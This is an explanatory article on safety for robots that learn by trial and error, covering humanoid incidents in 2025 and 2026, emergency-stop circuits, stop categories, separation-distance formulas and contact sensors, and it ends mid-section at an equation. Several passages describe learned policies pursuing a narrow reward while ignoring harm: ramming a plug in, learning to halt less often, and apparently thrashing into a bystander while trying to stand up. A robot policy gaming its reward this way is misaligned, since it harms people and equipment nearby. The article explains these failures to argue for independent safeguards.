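# Hardware safety signals and training environments for robots that learn

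## Why a robot that learns by trying needs protection first

In robot learning, a program works out a machine's movements from data or practice. A conventional factory arm repeats a path that someone has programmed and tested, but a learning robot also makes untested movements, especially while it trains. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that this practice can harm the robot, the things around it or people nearby. Engineers therefore add safeguards that do not learn, such as circuits that cut power to the motors, sensors that detect contact, and limits on force and speed.

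### How an arm learns to insert a plug

A robot arm on a workbench holds an electrical plug in its gripper, with a socket in front of it. A camera points at the socket, and sensors in the joints measure angles and speeds. The policy is the learned rule that turns these readings into movement commands, many times a second. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing numbers that training adjusts. The walking policy in *System Implementation*, a Carnegie Mellon University project page about a humanoid, is typical. It takes in joint positions, joint velocities and inertial readings, and outputs a torque (a turning force) for each joint.

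In reinforcement learning the policy improves through trial and error, and a number called the reward scores the results. For the plug, the reward might be 1 when the plug sits fully in the socket and 0 otherwise. One attempt, of perhaps twenty seconds, is an episode. After it comes the reset, in which the arm pulls the plug out and returns to its starting position. The training program searches for the policy π with the highest value of

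J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many episodes. A cracked socket lowers J only if someone has written a penalty for cracked sockets into the reward, or if the crack stops the plug from going in.

The arm starts without information about which movements earn the reward, so it has to try actions with unknown results. This is called exploration, and programmers often produce it by adding random noise to the commands.

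Imitation learning starts from a person's example instead. Someone steers the arm by remote control through many successful insertions, and the training program adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded commands. Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon explains in *Robot, Teach Thyself!*, in Communications of the ACM, that the drawback is the large number of demonstrations needed. In the same article, Alan Fern of Oregon State University recommends using imitation to learn a basic policy, then reinforcement learning to refine it. Vision-language-action models make the most extensive use of recorded examples. These large models take camera images and a written instruction ("put the plug in the socket") and output robot movements.

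Plug insertion is harder to make safe than it looks. Zhang and colleagues class it as a "contact-rich" task, meaning that it succeeds only through sustained contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. A rule against touching anything would protect the arm but make the job impossible. Position commands are also risky, because commanding the arm to a point inside a stiff surface produces a large force. If the arm's controller behaves like a spring of 5,000 newtons per metre (an illustrative figure), the arm presses on the socket plate with 50 newtons when its target is one centimetre behind the plate, and with 500 newtons when the target is ten centimetres behind it, if the motors can supply that much.

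### The argument for protection before training

The case for having protection in place before the first episode is based mostly on reasoning rather than experiment, and some parts of it apply more broadly than others.

When reinforcement learning starts from nothing, the numbers in the network are random, so the first commands are unrelated to the plug and close to arbitrary within the range the motors accept. The first commands are less arbitrary if the policy begins with imitation, because its movements resemble the demonstrations, and less arbitrary still if it has practised in simulation. But skills from a simulator typically need further tuning on the real machine, according to Communications of the ACM, and tuning by reinforcement learning brings exploration back. Demonstrations also don't cover every situation, so if the plug slips in the gripper in a way that no demonstrator met,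 the policy will produce commands that nobody has checked.

An untrained policy also cannot tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. A hand beside the socket changes some pixels in the camera image, but those pixels make no useful difference to the command until training has connected them with an outcome. A vision-language-action model has a real advantage because it has learned a great deal about hands and sockets from text and pictures before it moves an arm, but that knowledge does not cover the physical quantities it needs. Zhang and colleagues find that such models still make mistakes when they translate limits on force, region and tolerance into physical terms, and that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce.

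Practice does not correct this unless some signal registers the harm. Suppose the reward comes from a camera that checks whether the plug is seated. An arm that rams the plug in, cracks the housing and strains its own wrist gears still collects the full reward. If ramming is quicker than careful alignment, discounting by γ makes it the better policy. Harm to people can also go unregistered. *VIGOR* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some policies for getting a humanoid up after a fall are trained without vision, often on flat ground. Such a policy cannot distinguish an empty floor from one where somebody is kneeling, at least until a limb makes contact.

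Finally, trial and error depends on being able to repeat a trial. A reset returns the plug and the arm to their starting positions, but it cannot heal an injured finger. The problem is worse when the harm is rare. If one episode in a thousand would send the arm through the spot where a technician rests a hand, there is a 74% chance (0.999 to the power 300) that the first 300 episodes include no such movement. Those episodes would be weak evidence of safety, and they would give the robot no examples of the movement to learn from.

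The points about signals and about needing a source for the association between sight and outcome apply to every learning robot, even a toy. Whether anything irreversible can happen depends on the machine and its surroundings. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so an arm with ten kilograms of moving mass carries about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 20 joules at 2 metres per second. The surroundings matter as much. The slow arm can still trap a finger against the bench, while the fast one may be harmless to people if it is in a locked enclosure.

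An enclosure doesn't protect the socket or the gears, which is one reason to distinguish between kinds of harm. Damage to the robot costs money and interrupts training. Damage to objects may cost more, and if the arm keeps practising with a bent socket, it can spoil the training data without anyone noticing. No developer may accept injury to people as part of the learning process. A light arm behind a screen might need only modest force limits to protect its own parts, but an arm that a person can reach needs a system that detects danger and stops the motion, and that system must work before the first episode.

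### Humanoid mishaps in 2025 and 2026

Most recent public reports of robots moving out of control are about humanoids. The evidence is thin. It is mostly short videos, press accounts of them and AI-generated summaries in the OECD's incident database, and it seldom shows whether a learned policy produced the movement.

A Wall Street Journal report by John Keilman, which Mint carried in July 2026, mentioned a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they didn't know of any case in which one of the robots had seriously hurt or killed someone.

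In March 2026, the robot struck a table and scattered tableware at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Learning was probably not the cause. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that Haidilao told NBC News the robot's actions were preprogrammed. In Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the chain says staff had moved the robot closer to a table at a guest's request. But ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that, according to employees, someone had selected the high-energy dance by accident.

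Around the start of June 2026, a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 32 kilograms, kicked a boy in the stomach while spinning in a martial-arts routine at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. It staggered back a few steps and then continued the routine, as enikos.gr's *Βίντεο* describes, so the impact evidently triggered no lasting stop. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to the Shanghai Daily post in 24.hu's *Brutálisan hasba rúgott egy kisgyereket egy robot Kínában* (2026). The cause is unknown, as is the part, if any, that learning played. A learned policy is plausible, since Unitree trains new movements in a virtual environment from motion-capture recordings, as heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* explains.

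In two other cases, someone has named a policy as the cause. In one, a video from February 2026 shows a G1 falling over in front of a crowd, thrashing its limbs and hitting a man in the nose, which bleeds heavily. Eren Chen, who says he works for the rival firm Booster Robotics, blamed a reinforcement-learning policy "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, finds this credible because other G1s often thrash when they topple, but nobody has confirmed it. If Chen is right, the case closely fits the argument about signals, because the reward counted standing up but not hitting a person. The robot's kung fu and its recovery from falls may come from one network. *A Kung Fu Athlete Bot That Can Do It All Day* (2026) presents a method for training a single policy to do both, though there is no evidence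 that this robot used it.

In the other case, from July 2025, a Unitree H1 belonging to the robot-combat company REK flailed while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus came down, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv of REK said in Futurism's *I'm so sorry* that the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. That would be a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, because a policy trained only with its feet on the floor has no tested response to hanging in the air. The account comes from REK, which was seeking publicity, and Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, cautions that nobody has independently verified the clip.

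The role of learning in the remaining contacts with people is unknown. In February 2025, an H1 lunged at a visitor to a festival in Tianjin, and the OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) gives only "a programming or sensor error" as the reason. That December, a G1 kicked an engineer during a motion test (OECD, *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test*, 2025). The robot may have been copying a person's live movements, which need not involve learning on the spot. In early 2026, a humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu (OECD, *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 21 March, a Unitree robot struck a boy in the face at a show in Shaanxi (Mint, *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*).

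More incidents followed the July report. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid robot moved toward a customer, kicking and swinging its arms, after he pushed it. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the movements. Other accidents damaged only the robots. Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* describes a sprinting robot that overshot its stopping zone and buckled at the waist against a barrier during training for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August. On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip, and the company had not commented when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) was published. It is unknown whether learning contributed to either accident.

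None of these reports contradicts the makers' statement about serious injury, though one injury, a heavily bleeding nose, was fairly close to serious. The statement is only partly reassuring because the G1, which struck several of these people, weighs little more than 30 kilograms, while the newest humanoids approach 90 kilograms (200 pounds).

### Why the stop must not share the policy's software

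A developer could train the robot to stop by giving the policy an extra "halt" command and a penalty for hard contact. This is worth doing, but it cannot replace separate protection. If the camera image freezes, the policy chooses both its movements and when to halt from the same stale picture. If the program hangs, it sends no commands, including "halt". The policy often moves badly in situations missing from its training, where its halting is just as untested. Training can also make the policy halt less often, because an episode that ends early earns no reward for seating the plug.

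Suppose the policy issues a dangerous command in one episode out of 100, and a separate stop fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through in one episode out of 100,000. If the stop fails whenever the policy does, one gets through in one episode out of 100.

Protection needs to be physically as well as logically independent of the robot's control system. During a test in China in May 2025, an H1 hanging from a frame knocked over the computer that controlled it, and only a complete power shutdown stopped it, according to the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025). The entry attributes the incident to badly tuned balancing algorithms but doesn't establish whether they were learned. In September 2026 a humanoid at a demonstration in China kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands, and he had to retrieve it to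 regain control. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports no injury and no announced cause, so it is also unknown whether learning was involved. At the Cupertino restaurant, an employee held on to the robot while using her phone, apparently to look for the controls in an app, according to Jacobs' *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. At Tesla's factory in Austin, by contrast, another worker pressed the emergency stop when a robot for moving aluminium parts pinned a software engineer and dug its claws into his back and arm, according to Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026). Someone had forgotten to switch that robot off, and nothing in the account suggests that it used a learned policy.

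Cutting the power is not always safe, however. Brakes can usually hold an arm on a bench still, but a two-legged robot falls without power. An 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 630 joules, some thirty times the energy of the fast arm above. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Keilman that such a machine "can fall over and crush you", and a panel at the International Organization for Standardization expects to publish a standard on loss of stability by mid-2028. Some manufacturers respond by linking the protective software more closely with the working software. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia says in the same report, carried by Mint, that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". One good reason is that a controlled crouch requires knowledge of the robot's posture. The protective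 part can exchange information and remain independent so long as it still acts when the learned part sends meaningless data or none.

Protection of this kind limits the harm a bad movement can do, but it does not give the robot the experience it needs to learn better ones. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) summarises the views of Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that robots must learn from every unexpected situation and failure, and that a home with children, pets and clutter is nothing like a controlled factory. His firm has an interest in that conclusion, and one could equally argue that a robot should fail where someone has made failure harmless. Whoever sets up the arm with the plug therefore has to decide, before the first episode, what must be able to stop the robot and what it should learn from.

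## Emergency stops and the circuits that remove power

The arm with the plug needs a stop that is independent of its policy, usually a red button on the bench. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, and it overrides every other command. In a protective stop, a sensor or monitor triggers the same sequence without a person, for example when a laser scanner detects a leg near the bench. Both are safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury.

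### From the button to the brake

While the arm is allowed to move, a small current flows through each of two wire loops to a safety relay, a box with two internal switches in series. Each switch stays closed only while its loop carries current. Pressing the button forces apart a pair of contacts in each loop, which stops the currents. Springs then open both switches, cutting off the permission signal to the motor drives.

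A drive is an electronic circuit that feeds a motor timed pulses of current. Without the permission signal, it cannot form the pulses, so the motor produces no torque. The joint brakes then close. Each brake has a spring that pushes it shut and an electromagnet that holds it open, so it grips when the electromagnet loses power. In larger installations, a safety controller replaces the relay. This is typically a computer with two processors that check each other's results.

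This wiring is fail-safe because the most common faults have the same effect as pressing the button. If a wire breaks, a connector comes loose or the supply fails, the current stops, which stops the arm. If the button had to send a current to stop the robot, a severed cable would go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency.

The second loop protects against the opposite fault, in which current keeps flowing when it should not. Contacts can weld shut after many operations. If one does, the other channel still stops the arm, and the relay will not restart because its two channels are in different states. A short circuit between the loops could also feed current around an open contact, so many relays send brief test pulses down each loop at different times and trip if a pulse appears in the wrong loop. At the relay's output, a rigid link joins the power contacts to a small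 monitoring contact, which cannot close while a power contact is stuck shut. The relay checks this monitoring contact before every restart. Water in the relay's housing can still disable both channels at once. A welded contact in the button may also go unnoticed until the next press, so somebody should press the button regularly.

Pulling the button out again must not set the arm moving. A person has to give a separate reset command. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers to the main standard for safety circuits, explains that the circuit must detect a change in the reset signal. If a steady signal were enough, someone could tape the reset button down. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the American workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a robot restarted automatically.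 A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This restored the signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. A training program that starts each new episode by itself can likewise cause the robot to strike a person who is straightening the socket, unless the reset is outside the program's control.

The manual also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and adjustment rather than normal operation. For a learning robot, that phase may last for weeks. People who must stand within reach of the robot during this phase can carry an enabling switch, which allows movement only while they hold it in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. The robot runs in a manual mode that limits its speed to 250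 millimetres per second. The switch suits setting up and freeing jammed plugs, but it is impractical for bulk training, because someone would have to hold it for about 56 hours to run 10,000 twenty-second episodes.

A frozen program needs another kind of trigger, because people may not notice the freeze in time. A watchdog timer is a separate clock that the control program must keep resetting to zero. If the program freezes, the resets stop, and the timer stops the robot when it reaches a limit such as 20 milliseconds. The watchdog detects only missing resets, so it does not stop a policy that resets the timer and sends a dangerous command every 10 milliseconds.

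### Stop categories and safe torque off

Standards distinguish three stop categories by whether and when the circuit removes power from the motors. In a category 0 stop, the circuit removes power immediately, which Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls an uncontrolled stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control before the circuit removes power. In a category 2 stop, the motors also bring the machine to rest, but the power stays on.

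An emergency stop may use category 0 or category 1 but not category 2, according to *Stop Categories*, which cites the international standards ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 and the American NFPA 79. Category 2 can be used for protective stops. OSHA's manual describes an arm that stands still under power while a person is nearby, with a monitor that triggers a harder stop if the arm moves. Work can resume automatically once sensors confirm that everyone has left, which saves time and wear in a training run with many interruptions.

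A category 0 stop does not depend on the drive's control software, but the joints may come to rest at different moments, so the tool can swing off its path. In a category 1 stop, the motors usually keep the tool on its path and reduce wear on the brakes, if the drive works correctly. Designers limit that dependence with a timer. *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, from the motor-drive manufacturer SEW-EURODRIVE, equates category 1 with a function called SS1-t, which commands the drive to slow the motor and removes the torque after a set time, whether or not the motor has slowed. If the drive has failed and the timer allows 0.3 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second can travel another 30 centimetres before the brakes start to close.

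Safe torque off removes the motor's torque by blocking the pulses to the motor, whatever the software commands. SEW-EURODRIVE equates it with a category 0 stop. An arm stretched out horizontally, with ten kilograms centred half a metre from the shoulder, needs about 49 newton-metres of torque to stay there. After safe torque off, only the brake and some friction in the gears can hold it up. A freely falling weight drops about five centimetres in 0.1 seconds, a plausible time for a brake to close, and a worn brake may let the arm sink much further. *Stop Categories* advises a mechanical brake, or something equivalent, for vertical axes that could collapse. A category 1 stop has an advantage here because the brake can close while the motor still carries the load.

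### How reliable the circuit has to be

Any of these parts can fail, so ISO 13849-1 gives each safety function a performance level from a to e, based on how often it fails dangerously, for example by leaving the arm running when it should stop. For level d, a common requirement for industrial arms, the switch manufacturer IDEC gives a rate of at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation. Level e is ten times stricter. A function at the bottom of level a could fail dangerously after little more than a year.

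The rate applies to the whole chain. If the button, relay, drive and brake each fail dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, each part meets level d on its own, but the rates add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the complete stop only reaches level c. Designers estimate the rates from the expected life of the parts, the structure of the circuit and the share of faults that the circuit detects itself. A thousand arms running continuously at the upper limit of level d would have almost nine dangerous failures a year between them, although regular tests should reveal many of these before anyone needs the stop.

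A stop rated at performance level e is still inadequate if the function is specified wrongly, for example if it lets the machine travel half a metre too far. DGUV explains that the current edition of the standard requires designers to write down, for each safety function, what triggers it, what it must do, how long it may take, what happens if the energy supply fails and when the machine may restart. The guide also notes that the chapter on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so the chapter gives no method for assigning a performance level to a learned "halt" command.

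### Stopping time and separation distance

Suppose a tool is moving towards a person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, during which the tool covers 0.1 metres, and then the arm brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds. Its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so it covers another 0.15 metres, or 0.25 metres in total. In the same 0.4 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres. The tool and the person must be at least 0.89 metres apart when the sensor detects the person, before any allowances are added.

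The robot standards include the allowances in a single formula, which *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r,

where S_p is the protective separation distance. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, has taken the separation formulas into a binding annex. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) writes out the terms for the person's movement and the robot's reaction, using v_h and v_r for the speeds of person and robot, T_r for the reaction time and T_s for the stopping time.

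| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, v_r T_r | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | Depends on the sensor |
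| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Often very small |

C can be large because a scanner at ankle height detects legs, and a person leaning forward may have a hand most of an arm's length ahead of their legs.

ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, reaches the same result by another route. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula for a moving hazard as

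S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z.

K is the person's speed, T is the whole time from detection to standstill, D_DS is the allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z covers measurement error and similar uncertainties. The hazard's own movement is

S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_s²,

where v₀ is its starting speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a any acceleration before braking and t_s the reaction time of the safety circuit. In the example, d is 3.33 metres per second squared and a is zero, so S_M is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 metres. K × T is 0.64 metres, and the total is again 0.89.

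A learned policy may be speeding the arm up at the moment of detection, so the acceleration term needs care. If the arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the 0.1 seconds, it begins braking at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.36 seconds to stop and travels about 0.33 metres in total. Entering the original speed of 1 metre per second into the formula as Pilz prints it gives only 0.25 metres, because no term accounts for the higher speed during braking. Entering 1.2 metres per second gives 0.35 metres, a slight overestimate that leaves a safety margin. A developer should therefore use the highest speed the arm can reach before the brakes act, rather than its normal speed under the policy.

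The stopping figures also need checking. *Safe physical HRI* uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, so the person's movement alone requires a separation of 0.85 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 metres, before allowances for the sensor, for an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds over 50 millimetres. Braking at a constant rate from that speed in the same time would take 250 millimetres, which would raise the separation to about 0.44 metres. Measurements are a better basis, and Pilz states that the highest of ten measured response times should be used. For an arm that learns, the measurements should include its heaviest load and most awkward posture, since it may encounter both while exploring.

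An emergency stop button adds a delay because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, the tool in the example travels another metre. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, explains that an emergency stop counts as a "complementary protective measure", a backup for other safeguards.

### Hardware and software stops in one learning cell

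A project at a Doosan Robotics training programme in Seoul put several kinds of stop on one machine. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a six-jointed Doosan M0609 arm that assembles a seven-piece puzzle cube. The policy explored in simulation for roughly 100,000 episodes, and the real arm carried out only the 5,247 sequences that the program predicted would succeed. This already removes much of the danger, because the arm never acts on the arbitrary commands of early training.

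The cell has four stops. A physical button disconnects the power. A software stop sends a message through ROS 2, a system that passes messages between a robot's programs. A microphone picks up the spoken Korean word *meomchwo* ("stop"). The arm also stops automatically when it detects an external force above 5 newtons. Oh and colleagues state that all four act within 100 milliseconds and bring the robot to a controlled stop, decelerating at no more than 2 metres per second squared.

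The claimed 100 milliseconds cannot be the time to standstill, except at low speed. At the reported deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop, and only an arm slower than 0.2 metres per second could stop in time. The claim makes sense for most of the stops if it refers to the delay before braking begins, but it does not fit the emergency stop button, which cuts the power and so leaves no controller to limit the deceleration.

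The claim is wrong for the voice stop on either reading. The results section gives an average stopping time of 1.2 seconds, including deceleration, and a person can walk 1.9 metres in that time. Most of the delay probably comes from the recording, because the system sends audio in one-second pieces to a speech-recognition service over the network. If the network fails, a local program takes over and recognises 78% of basic commands. According to Oh and colleagues, the system recognised the stop word every time, but they don't give the number of attempts. It recognised the start word 94% of the time, and accuracy fell to 87% when the speaker was two metres from the microphone.

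More importantly, the stops differ in what must still be working when they are needed. The software stop requires a running program at both ends of the message, and the force stop also requires a sensor. Oh and colleagues list infinite loops and excessive waits among the causes of failed assemblies, and a program in that state might not act on a stop message. A button that disconnects the power does not depend on the program. The project recorded no collisions in 100 trials, but that result is compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%, and it is weak evidence of how the stops would perform during a fault.

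Software can still be suitable for stopping robots. A safety controller also runs software, but it has duplicated hardware, a small program that engineers have checked in detail, and a known response to its own faults. The extra triggers in the Soma-cube cell are useful too. A voice command can help someone whose hands are full, and a force sensor can react before anyone reaches the button. The protection would be much stronger if the force signal went directly to a safety relay and the voice command remained a convenience.

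### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stopped arm can keep hurting someone if it has pinned their hand against the bench. A category 2 stop holds the arm in place with its motors, and a category 0 or 1 stop holds it with its brakes. OSHA's manual distinguishes contact that traps a body part from contact that leaves it free to move away. People need a way to free a trapped hand, such as a manual brake release or a slow movement of the arm back along the path it took. Automatic retreat is quicker, but the arm could back into another person.

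A gripper that relies on suction or motor force may also drop what it is holding when it loses power. *Stop Categories* suggests category 2 for equipment that needs power to stay safe, but an emergency stop cannot use category 2, so the gripper needs another way to hold on, such as a spring that keeps its jaws closed or a separate supply that the emergency stop leaves on. For air-powered cylinders, DGUV mentions non-return valves, which trap the air inside. It also allows designers to specify one safety function for when energy is available and another for when it is not.

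Stopping a machine can itself cause harm, and this problem is older than robotics. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the riders. For a robot arm on a bench, good brakes and a suitable gripper solve most of the problem, but brakes alone do not keep a two-legged robot upright.

In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt writes that defects and software errors, as well as a power cut, can make a robot fall. He considers the fall a danger to people if the robot weighs more than 30 kilograms, and says its safety functions may have to meet level e, depending on the surroundings. Brandt prefers specialised machines to humanoids, which suits his employer, since he is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells arms for fixed mounting. The mechanics of the fall are not in doubt, however.

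The separation distance in the worked example does not cover a fall either. ISO (2024) excludes gravity falls from the scope of ISO 13855. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall that topples like a rigid pole can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres, well beyond the reach of its arms, with its head moving at up to roughly 7 metres per second.

A humanoid should have an emergency stop, even though ISO (2006), a since-replaced edition of the emergency-stop standard, exempted machines on which such a stop "would not lessen the risk". Stopping a humanoid can make it fall, but a fall may be the lesser harm if the robot is already kicking someone. It would be more sensible to make the fall less dangerous than to omit the stop.

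Neura Robotics, a German company, proposes a controlled collapse. In Keilman's report, carried by Mint, founder David Reger says the 80-kilogram 4NE1 first tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The idea is sound in principle, because a robot that folds downwards strikes a much smaller area, and a drop of 0.8 metres ends at about 4 metres per second even if the legs absorb nothing. However, folding in a chosen direction takes power, working joints and knowledge of the robot's posture, and a serious fault may remove any of them. A controlled collapse is also closer to a category 1 stop than to a category 0 stop, so it needs a fallback for a dead battery. Motors with short-circuited windings resist being turned, which could slow the descent but would not control its direction.

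Other companies build robots without legs. Dexmate, in California, puts the battery and electronics of its long-armed robot into a wheeled base, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin said of it, "It will not fall." That is correct when the robot is at rest on a level floor with its centre of mass above the base, and staying upright then takes no power. Hard braking can still tip it. If the centre of mass is 0.4 metres high and 0.3 metres behind the front edge of the base, the robot begins to tip forwards at a deceleration of about 7.4 metres per second squared. If the arms hold a load high and forward, so that the centre of mass is 0.8 metres high and only 0.1 metres behind the edge, the limit is about 1.2. The robot must therefore brake more gently when its arms are extended, which lengthens the stopping distance. An arm on a bolted-down base does not have this problem.

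The only public evidence for both designs is their makers' own claims. Keilman's report contains no impact forces, count of test falls or tipping limits, and the planned standard for balancing robots is still some way from completion. During training, developers can take the simpler approach of hanging the humanoid from a frame that catches it when the power is cut, so that even a category 0 stop does little harm. The frame has to withstand a robot thrashing at full strength, which the crane holding REK's H1 did not. The control computer and the stop button should also be out of the robot's reach.

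## Sensing contact and deciding when it is dangerous

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger, so an arm that practises for hours also needs protective stops. These require a contact sensor, which is any device that detects touch or contact force, and a rule to decide which contacts are dangerous. For the arm with the plug, the rule is the harder part, because the arm has to press firmly on the socket but must not press as firmly on a hand.

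### Four kinds of contact sensor

Robots can detect contact from measurements at the motors, the joints, the wrist or the surface. The figures in the table are typical, and individual products differ.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it is blind | Speed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | The motor's effort, before the gears | Light touches hidden by gear friction | Thousands of readings per second, though most need smoothing | Friction changes with temperature and wear, so the estimate drifts |
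| Joint torque sensor | The twist between the gears and the next part of the arm | Contacts nearer the base than the joint, and forces aimed at its axis | About 1,000 readings per second | Its zero point drifts, or an overload bends it permanently |
| Wrist force sensor | Three forces and three torques between arm and gripper | Everything above the wrist | Hundreds to thousands of readings per second | It drifts, a hard collision damages it, or a cable tugs on it |
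| Sensitive skin | Pressure on the surface it covers | Gaps, bare parts and usually the tool | About 25 to several hundred readings per second | Punctures, worn patches, broken wires, and vibration that resembles touch |

Sensing contact through motor current needs almost no extra hardware, because the drive already has to measure the current. The torque at the joint is the current multiplied by the motor's torque constant and the gear ratio, minus the torque lost to friction in the gears. If that friction is uncertain by 8 newton-metres (an illustrative figure), the controller can miss a 10-newton push at the end of a 0.8-metre arm, or an 80-newton push 10 centimetres from the joint's axis, where the push has much less leverage.

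A joint torque sensor is on the far side of the gears from the motor, which removes most of the uncertainty about friction. It is usually a slightly flexible metal part with strain gauges, whose electrical resistance changes as the part twists. The sensor still can't measure a force aimed straight at the joint's axis, however large, because that force produces no torque about the axis.

A wrist sensor gives the best measurement of the force on the plug, but it also measures the force needed to accelerate the gripper. Accelerating a one-kilogram gripper at 5 metres per second squared produces a reading of 5 newtons, which was the force-stop threshold in the Soma-cube cell. The controller can subtract this force if it has the right mass and acceleration. The wrist sensor may not detect the robot's elbow hitting someone.

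A skin measures contact where it happens and needs no model of the arm. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes AIRSKIN, a commercial skin of soft pads for industrial arms. Each pad is a closed shell with a compressor and a pressure sensor inside. A touch raises the pressure, and the pad outputs a single value, so the readings show which pad was touched but not where on it. The computer in their setup received about 25 readings per second from each pad, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels about 4 centimetres between readings.

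Fabric skins can be faster and have finer resolution. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attached patches of pressure-sensitive fabric to a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each patch measures 16 by 8 centimetres, has 128 sensing points and takes 300 readings per second. Fast movements shake the fabric, so the program sets a threshold for each point based on its noise during normal motion and reacts only when a connected group of points responds. The patches cover the parts that collide most often, such as the wrists, elbows and knees, and the system does not detect blows elsewhere. In another design, ACES, each sensor transmits only when touched, with a constant delay of 1 millisecond, according to Design Engineering.

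Combining sensors with different blind spots closes many of the gaps. A finger that slips between two sensor pads may still produce a measurable torque at the robot's elbow, and a sensor skin can detect a push near the base that has too little leverage for the joint sensors to register. But more sensors also mean more faults, and OSHA warns that a malfunctioning sensor can endanger the workers who go in to fix it.

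### Estimating contact from momentum

A robot arm without touch-sensitive skin can detect contact by comparing its actual motion with the motion a model predicts. When nothing touches the arm, its motion depends only on motor torque, gravity, friction and inertia, which the model takes into account. A difference between the actual and predicted motion therefore points to an outside force or an error in the model.

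The law of motion for a robot in contact, which Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, set out in a more general form, is

M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) = τ + τ_c.

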